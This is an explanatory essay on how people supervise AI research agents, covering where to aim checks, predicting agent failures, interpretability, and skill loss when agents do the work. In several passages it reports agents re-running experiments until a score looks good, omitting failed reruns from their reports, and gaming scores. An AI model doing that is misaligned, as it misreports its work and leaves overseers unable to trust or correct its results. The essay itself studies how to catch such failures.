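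Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem on every calculator, although only one of the three types needed clearing. They didn't know the machines well, but the habit took almost no effort and worked on all of them. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people forget the details of systems they haven't used for a while, and that they mix up similar devices.

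Someone who supervises machine-learning work has to understand how two systems behave: the agent that writes the code and reports the results, and the model that the agent is training. In the arithmetic project, that means expecting the agent to repeat runs until a score looks good and expecting the small model to fail on longer problems. An experienced researcher may have excellent instincts about small models without knowing that her agent leaves failed runs out of its summaries.

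Knowing how either system works is different from being able to predict what it does. Printing all four billion of a model's weights would teach a person almost nothing about what it will answer, but after reading a thousand of its answers they may predict the next one quite well without looking at a single weight.

*No, I Don’t Read My Code*, an essay by a data scientist who programs with Claude Code, applies this distinction to software. The writer had made maps with a library called Leaflet and couldn't say which of its functions the code used. The essay argues that programmers need only "model" their code, not fully understand it. Modeling means knowing what should come out for a given input, what would be surprising, and where the code is most likely to break. Prototypes require little of this knowledge, but production software requires a lot. One reader replied that this may be fine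 for a map, which people can check by looking at it, but that "subtle but believable errors" will get into the analysis itself if nobody understands that code. The reader and the essay disagree about whether anyone can know where code will fail without reading it.

### Aiming the checks

The argument for supervisors having a mental model is that they have time to check only part of what agents produce, and that agents' failures cluster in certain kinds of work. If so, a supervisor who can predict which kinds can aim her checks there, rather than waste most of them on work that was fine.

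Suppose an agent finishes 100 tasks in a week and its supervisor has time to check 20. Eighty of the tasks are edits to training scripts, which the agent gets right 95 per cent of the time. The other 20 involve splitting data into training and test sets without letting copies of the test questions slip into the training set, and the agent gets these right only half the time. The expected number of errors is

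$$80 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.5 = 14$$

She will catch about three of the 14 errors if she checks 20 tasks at random, and ten if she checks the 20 data splits instead. To catch ten with random checks, she would have to check about 71 tasks.

Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect to help. If a share $h$ of her checks falls on data splits, and she always recognises an error when she looks, the expected number she catches is

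$$20\,[\,0.5h + 0.05(1-h)\,] = 1 + 9h$$

Random checking gives $h = 0.2$. With $h = 0.6$ she catches 6.4 errors. But if she wrongly believes that the script edits are the risky part and checks only those, $h$ is zero and she catches one error, fewer than if she had no mental model and checked at random.

| Where the 20 checks go | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| All on data splits | 10 | 4 |
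| 15 on data splits, 5 at random among the rest | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| All at random | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| All on script edits | 1 | 13 |

If she keeps a few random checks, she catches about two fewer errors a week, but she has a chance of noticing if the agent starts to fail at something she thought was safe.

The benefit of aiming checks depends on how strongly the failures cluster. If the same 14 errors were spread evenly across all 100 tasks, aimed checks would catch no more of them than random checks. METR's data suggest that failures cluster, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

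A supervisor can also focus her checks where an error would do the most damage, which requires knowing the project more than knowing the agent. A mistake in the scoring code can spoil every later result, so that code is worth checking even if the agent rarely gets it wrong.

### Relying on things without understanding them

People rely on many things without knowing how they work. Engineers trust compilers, the programs that translate their code into instructions for the chip, though few could write one. Patients take medicines they couldn't explain, and scientists build on the work of colleagues in other specialities.

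In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that this kind of reliance can be fully rational. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe it too, even if they can't follow the evidence. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was calculated. If each had insisted on checking everything, the result would have been out of date long before they finished.

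On this view, a layperson usually can't rationally overrule someone they accept as an expert, because only another expert can judge whether an objection is sound. Hardwig allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or won't admit a mistake. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, because experts can detect bias by testing the argument itself.

Hardwig's argument is difficult to extend to agents. The agents in InnovationEval left their reruns out of their reports, and others have gamed their scores. A supervisor who can't test an agent's argument has to predict whether the agent will omit things, so she needs some mental model of the agent even if she doesn't need its evidence. Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust must end with someone who does have the evidence. In physics that person is a colleague, but if agents do all the work,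 the chain may end with just another program.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that a layperson has no evidence for an expert's claim itself. If an expert's word can count as evidence, its strength should depend on how often that expert has been right about similar things. What the agent in the example says would then be good evidence that a script edit works, but hardly any evidence about a data split.

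Philosophers of medicine have had a similar debate about AI systems that diagnose patients. Alex John London argues that doctors should care more about a system's tested accuracy than about whether anyone can explain its outputs, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate systems "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood.

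Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, concede that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against refusing all opaque systems. They reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't by itself make a patient better, because the outcome also depends on what doctors do with it. If doctors avoid a system they can't interpret, a slightly less accurate one they can interpret may help more patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous opaque systems but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Agents that run experiments overnight are closer to the autonomous systems.

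The aspirin example shows that people can do without knowledge of a mechanism, but not without knowledge of behaviour. Doctors know what aspirin treats, what its side effects are and who shouldn't take it, and what they learned stayed useful because aspirin didn't change. Compilers change, but slowly, and their makers document the changes. Colleagues at least tend to make familiar mistakes. Agents change quickly and can fail in unfamiliar ways, so supervisors have more trouble learning how they behave.

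### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. If $p$ is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

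$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0$$

so $p$ has to be above 0.8. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to distrust Marvin.

Workers learned well when Marvin always failed on one group of objects and never on the rest. In one session it failed on every small circle and nothing else. The worker first distrusted small red circles, then small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds realised that colour didn't matter. Workers also improved when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the group, as long as it never failed on anything else. But when it failed on 85 per cent of the group and 15 per cent of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half made the right choice.

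The agent that edits scripts and splits data also fails on both sides of the boundary, so its supervisor faces the harder version of the problem. The gap between failure rates of 5 and 50 per cent is smaller than the one the workers couldn't learn. Real tasks also differ in far more ways than Marvin's objects did. If each task has ten yes-or-no features, two of them can define a risky group in 180 ways, and the supervisor has to find the right one. Her advantages over a worker playing for pennies are that she knows the subject and can record every check and analyse the results statistically.

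People also draw conclusions about a model from very little evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. People expected a model that had one skill to have related skills too, but this was often wrong. Llama 2, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a simple sum wrong. It also kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

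Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to imitate these judgements and used it to estimate how well eight models would do if people chose which questions to give them. GPT-4 did best when people used a model whenever they were at least 50 per cent sure it would answer correctly, but worst when they needed to be 99 per cent sure, because its good answers made them overconfident about its other answers. The gap at 99 per cent was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392, and it came from simulated people who had seen only one answer.

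Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can beat another on every question and still do worse in use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a better one can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Users of the first model will learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the second may assume that it can do all of mathematics and give it questions that it gets wrong.

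AI models still fail in odd ways, even though GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now very old and people have had more time to get used to AI. The agents in the shadow evaluations could repair crashing machines but ran over the page limit. A supervisor who judged difficulty by her own experience would have expected trouble with the machines and wouldn't have thought to check the page count.

### When the model changes

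A supervisor who learns an agent's weaknesses may have to start again when a new version comes out a few months later. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which updating an AI to a more accurate version made human-AI teams perform worse, because the new version made errors on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

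In the 100-task example, the supervisor can miss more errors after the agent improves. Suppose a new version gets 90 per cent of both kinds of task right, so it makes ten errors a week instead of 14. If she still checks only the 20 data splits, she catches two errors and misses eight, up from four with the old version.

Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) describes an agent's ability as the sum of contributions from its model and its scaffold, and its results suggest that the environment and the grading set-up also matter substantially. What a supervisor learned about Claude in one scaffold may therefore not hold in another. If she uses several agents at once, she may also confuse their habits, as Norman's subjects did with their calculators.

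*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases, so that users don't have to discover its weaknesses through mistakes. This works only for failures that the developers have found, and they have to update the descriptions with every release.

Some of a supervisor's knowledge still applies after a new model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from different companies, yet both repeated runs in search of a lucky result in InnovationEval. Behavior like this is worth looking for in any new agent until random checks show that it has stopped. A supervisor's knowledge of machine learning, such as how much scores vary between seeds, doesn't depend on the agent.

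### Software that predicts failures

A supervisor doesn't have to predict which tasks an agent will get wrong if a program can do it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a program that makes this prediction before the agent starts, using only fixed properties of the task. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen failure.

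The 100-task example gives a sense of how good that is. Imagine a supervisor who knows exactly which tasks are data splits and ranks them all as riskier than the script edits. Ten of the 14 failures are data splits, and 76 of the 86 successes are script edits. If ties count as half, her AUROC is

$$\frac{10}{14}\cdot\frac{76}{86} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{14}\cdot\frac{10}{86} + \frac{4}{14}\cdot\frac{76}{86}\right) \approx 0.80$$

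On software repairs, the program predicts failures about as well as a supervisor who knows the two kinds of task perfectly, though this comparison is rough because the tasks are different.

Ge and colleagues predict an agent's success on a task from features such as the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution, though a supervisor wouldn't have the correct solution to a new task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold on 5,230 tasks.

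Such predictors learn from earlier tasks with recorded outcomes. Benchmarks provide thousands of these for verifiable work because a program grades the results. In open-ended research, an expert has to judge each result, and the shadow evaluations produced only a few verdicts after months of effort. Software is therefore best at choosing what to check in work where automatic tests already do much of the checking. AI reviewers don't remove this problem, because people still have to choose which of the reviewers' verdicts to check.

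Supervisors also can't tell whether a particular attempt is going wrong just by predicting that the task is hard. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that an agent's uncertainty partway through a long task is of limited use for predicting failure. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so an agent may recover after being unsure or fail after being confident.

A supervisor could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their own success better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better. Overconfidence is less of a problem for choosing what to check than for deciding how many checks to make,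 because choosing requires only a correct ranking of the tasks. If an agent gives script edits a 99 per cent chance of success and data splits 90 per cent, both numbers may be too high, but the supervisor can still tell that the data splits need more checking if the order is right.

### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

Understanding how the model in training is likely to behave helps a supervisor decide which experiments to run and which results to doubt. If she expects a small gain and the agent reports an enormous one, she knows to look for test questions in the training data.

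Careful human predictions take a lot of time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts in language processing predicted which research idea in each of 45 pairs would work better. Each prediction combined the views of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. No laboratory could spend that much expert time on every experiment its agents propose.

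In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench competitions. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would go up or down. It was less accurate about the size of the change, with predictions that accounted for about half of the variation in the real changes ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under a simple bell-curve model, picking the idea with the highest prediction gives on average $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70 per cent, of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes, so a supervisor who relied on them might distrust a real breakthrough.

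Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for a competition about abusive comments but only 0.39 for one about recognising dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02. Someone who had seen only Astra's good predictions would have had no reason to expect the bad ones. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether an experienced researcher would do better.

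Models predict the results of experiments better when they have records of earlier ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 such records from nine research settings. The experiments took over 171,000 hours on high-end chips. Lessons drawn from the records raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. Adding these lessons could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. A laboratory's records can therefore partly replace a senior researcher's memory, and they remain useful when the laboratory changes models.

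Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested something closer to supervision. They had 24 human experts and 20 models each direct a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on research problems with a numerical score. The person or model in charge described an experiment, read the agent's report and decided what to try next, but never saw the code. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt was the human standard. By their measure, Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

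AI did better here than Anthropic's test of next steps would have suggested, and the result shows that experiments can go well without a person who has a mental model of the network being trained. It is weaker evidence about supervising a real agent, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and designed them to give quick, easily verified feedback. They also had AI monitors review every message between the coding agent and whoever was directing it, and they audited the runs for cheating. Directing an agent without reading its code is much safer when someone else is already checking that its reports are honest.

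### What explanations and interpretability add

Interpretability research tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. Some methods ask the model for an explanation in words, and others analyse the signals inside the network. A simple way to test whether either kind of explanation improves a supervisor's mental model is to have her predict the model's behaviour on new cases with and without the explanation.

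Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4 per cent with it. Each figure covers 700 questions and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

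The explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question. At other times they misled people. For example, after GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly inferred that it would call police work dangerous. A supervisor who becomes more confident but no more accurate is worse off, because she will probably check less.

That study was small and tested an old model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests newer models in seven subject areas and finds that their explanations do help an observer predict what they will do. It also finds that models have some information about themselves that outside observers lack, which is a reason to ask both the agent that did the work and a separate reviewer.

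Hatherley and colleagues point out that the explanations researchers extract from an opaque system afterwards only approximate what the system computed and often leave most of it out. An explanation that suits an engineer may also be useless to a doctor. Most importantly for a supervisor, explaining how a system reached a conclusion is different from justifying it, which means giving reasons to think the conclusion is right. For example, an accurate account of why an agent chose the best of ten runs wouldn't make the result any more reliable.

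Signals inside a network could be more useful as an alarm than as an explanation. The TabPFN agent failed to build an alarm of this kind. With a reliable one, the supervisor could check whatever set it off without understanding the signal. Somebody would still have to test the alarm on known failures and retest it whenever the model changed.

Interpretability can also suggest where to look for errors. Suppose researchers inspect an AI grader and find that it responds strongly to the length of an answer. The supervisor can then test whether length is distorting the grades by checking short answers that the grader marked down and long ones that it passed. The finding alone doesn't prove that any particular grade is wrong.

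## What happens to people's understanding when agents do the work?

A supervisor who knows that data splits go wrong more often than script edits probably learned this by writing a few data splits. If agents write all of them, she no longer learns this way, and the people hired after her may never get the chance. Experiments suggest that people learn less from unfamiliar work when an AI model does it for them, although the loss depends on how they use the model. Experts may also lose skills they already have, but this is less certain.

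### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem decades ago in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

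Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing whether it worked, so classroom lessons can't replace practice. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than it did during normal running.

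Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator does. The operator therefore can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

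The first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants depended on these operators' skills, which later operators would never acquire.

### Which parts apply to machine learning

Time pressure mostly doesn't carry over to machine-learning work. A pilot can't stop the aircraft to work out what is wrong, but a researcher can usually stop a training run, study the logs and resume from a saved copy of the weights. (An agent that is breaking into other computers is an exception.) Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't in a hurry. Boredom matters less too, since an AI monitor can read every line of a log, though somebody still has to notice if the monitor stops working.

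Engineers learn to diagnose failed training runs largely through practice and feedback. An engineer who has repaired fifty broken runs will often recognise what is wrong with the next one. If an agent makes the repairs, she sees only a line in a summary. People who join a laboratory now may not spend years training models by hand, as today's senior researchers did.

Supervisors also get less practice at diagnosing faults as agents improve. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a week for its supervisor. If it fails at one in five, she has four faults a week to diagnose and stays in practice. If it fails at one in 500, she gets a fault about every six months. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

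Some of the knowledge that people lose in machine learning would soon have been out of date anyway, because methods for training models change every few years, unlike the chemistry in a chemical plant, which stays the same for decades.

### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn when AI helps with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

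The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores probably wasn't chance, but its size is uncertain. With 26 people in each group, the estimated gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

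The gap was largest on debugging questions, which is a problem for supervision because much of that job is finding faults in other people's code. The gap is probably due to the people without AI running into three times as many errors during the tasks, as the news site PPC Land reports, and having to fix them by themselves.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

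| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
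| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The people who repeatedly asked the AI to check their code were the slowest and learned the least, so spending time on the code wasn't enough by itself for people to learn.

However, the programmers chose these habits themselves. Someone who asks how a library works may be a better learner with or without AI, and the best score comes from just two people. The random assignment supports the conclusion that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but it doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss.

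More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So coding experience didn't prevent people who used AI from learning less about something new. But all the participants were beginners with Trio, so the trial didn't test whether AI erodes what people already know. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to study the code than an engineer who has to maintain it for a year.

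Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more understanding with agents than with a chat assistant, because they don't have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but the study used a chat assistant built on an old model, so its results can't confirm it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across controlled experiments. People perform better on a task with AI, but their later performance without it stays flat or falls, depending a lot on how they interact with it. The paper argues that if AI were eroding learning at scale, people might not notice, because companies collect data on what people produce with AI and hardly ever on what they could do alone. It doesn't claim that this erosion is already happening.

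### Do experts lose what they already know?

The most direct evidence about experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study covered only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop may reflect fading skill or attention, but the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also have caused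 it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Their odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among these doctors, though a smaller loss is still possible.

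Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would be much less reassuring for engineers who use agents every day than for doctors who can stop using AI. Another difference is that AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

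Learners have done better with this kind of AI than the programmers did with theirs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The programmers' assistant could take over the whole task, but this AI points to a spot that the trainee still has to examine. That gives trainees immediate feedback on what they had or hadn't seen, which may be why they did better.

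An agent that writes, runs and repairs an experiment leaves a researcher even less to practise. But spotting polyps is a visual skill, while knowing why a training run failed is more like medical knowledge. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that expert researchers would lose skill, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

### Proofs that arrive before anyone understands them

Mathematicians have recently had to make sense of finished work they didn't do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that when OpenAI released 372 results in October, people appeared to understand almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. She asked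 OpenAI's Astra for reasonable versions of two properties that a central part of the construction should have, and it pieced them together from claims scattered across the paper.

AI can help people recover understanding as well as skip it. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) mentions that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, got a better-written version of the same proof by asking Claude for one. Gasarch predicts that people will read these proofs, understand them and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this will take time.

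Moshkovitz knew which two properties to ask about because she had worked on the problem for years. A student without that background could also have asked Astra for an explanation, but would have had more trouble telling whether it covered the part that mattered.

### Days when everything breaks

In anonymous comments published in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, employees describe something close to Bainbridge's problem of taking over. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another felt on good days that nothing they did mattered, because everything was automated. On days when everything broke and they didn't understand why, they realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

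A third comment is about favours between colleagues, such as helping someone get a script running. Each favour used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", but Claude has made many of them unnecessary. As a result, people may know less about one another's projects, including whom to ask when an agent is stuck.

Anthropic chose these comments, so they can't show how common such feelings are. They also don't show whether the person who felt lost soon sorted things out.

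### Asking authors to explain their own papers

Universities and conferences used to treat a good paper as evidence that its author understood the subject, but STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer does. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The committee doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

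Every submission to STOC 2027 therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference has also capped submissions at five per author, made them public and ended anonymity.

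The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list has 1,665. It is too early to know whether the videos help, because authors will not learn the committee's decisions until February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*.

A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote and nobody interrupts. Live questions are harder to prepare for. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They would then test the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example through a "chalk talk". A short list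 makes this practical, since a committee couldn't question a candidate closely on thirty papers.

Some employers have dropped tests instead. One manager who recruits for Anthropic no longer holds coding interviews, on the grounds that Claude outperforms people in them (Cawley, 2026). Interviews that only test whether someone can write code are less useful now, but employers still need to find out whether candidates can understand it.

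Questioning every author in person would take a lot of expert time. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the questioning with a program that writes an exam about a manuscript, which the author then takes under supervision. It was tested on 31 researchers, and in about nine of ten comparisons, an exam on a paper the participant had written scored higher than one on a paper they hadn't. An author who left the work to an agent and then read the result carefully is a harder case, though if she passes, she arguably has the understanding the exam is meant to test for.

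These tests also affect what people bother to learn. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student in applied mathematics, urges institutions to announce now which human activities they will value, and then to reward those activities with jobs, publications and awards.

### Does understanding move up a level?

An optimistic reply is that people will understand different things, as happened when programmers stopped writing assembly language. Assembly spells out every small instruction to the chip, such as copying a number from one place to another. From the late 1950s, languages like Fortran let programmers write a formula instead, and a compiler turned it into instructions. Most programmers today can't write assembly, but they build far more ambitious programs than assembly programmers did.

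The comparison works well when the higher level has a precise meaning of its own. A programmer can work out what a line of Python will do without looking at the chip's instructions, because Python defines what that line does. Mathematics can be similar. Kearns and Roth, writing for Amazon Science, compare the language of proofs to a programming language. They understood why their theorem about chains of learners should be true, even though the AI had worked out the details.

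Instructions in English are less precise than code. "Split the scans into training and test sets" could mean splitting them by scan or by patient. If scans of the same patient end up in both sets, the model may do well by recognising patients, which would make its score too high. An agent has to make decisions of this kind, which a compiler doesn't. A researcher who has never split a data set may not know there is a decision to make, so she needs some lower-level knowledge even to give a good instruction.

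Another difference, described in an essay published by O'Reilly, is that higher-level languages made programming a better way to learn, whereas agents take the programming away. People writing assembly had to know in advance what they were doing, but people writing Python often come to understand a problem by writing the program. The essay's writer asked Claude Code to animate Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. The animation worked, but the writer was bothered that they still didn't really understand the algorithm.

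That gap may not matter, and the writer admits to never having needed the algorithm. Researchers can also do without knowing many details of their code if they know what an experiment compared and why. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts directed a coding agent without ever seeing its code. But they had presumably written plenty of code before, so their results don't show that someone could learn to direct an agent this way without ever having written code.

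### Staying in practice

The easiest habit to adopt is asking an agent for explanations and then asking follow-up questions, as the best learners in the Trio experiment did. Researchers could test whether the habit itself helps by repeating the experiment and randomly assigning some people to ask follow-up questions. Shen and Tamkin also cite research in which students benefited from interviews and discussions about their code, so a chalk talk may improve understanding as well as test it.

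Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A machine-learning team could have each researcher train a small model without agents once a month, or diagnose a past run that failed. Past failures are good practice because the team knows the cause and can tell people whether they found it. But past failures can't prepare people for faults nobody has seen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses.

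Regular practice needn't cost much. Suppose a researcher works without agents one day in twenty, and agents make her four times as productive on the other days. Her output falls from 4 to

$$0.95 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 3.85$$

which is a loss of just under 4 per cent. It can't exceed 5 per cent however good the agents become. People may still refuse, as some developers did when METR asked them to do half of their tasks without AI.

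Requiring a person to sign every agent's report probably achieves little, because people can sign a report without taking it in, just as operators can fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Better summaries might even do harm. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process if the display was so clear that they didn't have to think about it.

A researcher could write down what she expects before she opens the agent's results. Neither Bainbridge nor Shen and Tamkin tested this, but it takes a minute and gives her the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need. After fifty experiments, she could also see from her notes whether her predictions were improving.

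## How soon could agents take over the rest?

People at AI companies still do most of the choosing and checking. Several prominent forecasts put the arrival of agents that can also do this work in 2027 or 2028. Much of the recent shift towards earlier dates comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. It is much less clear whether that pace will give agents research judgement.

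### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they weren't unanimous.

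The main public evidence is a trend in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. Anthropic rates them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimates that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

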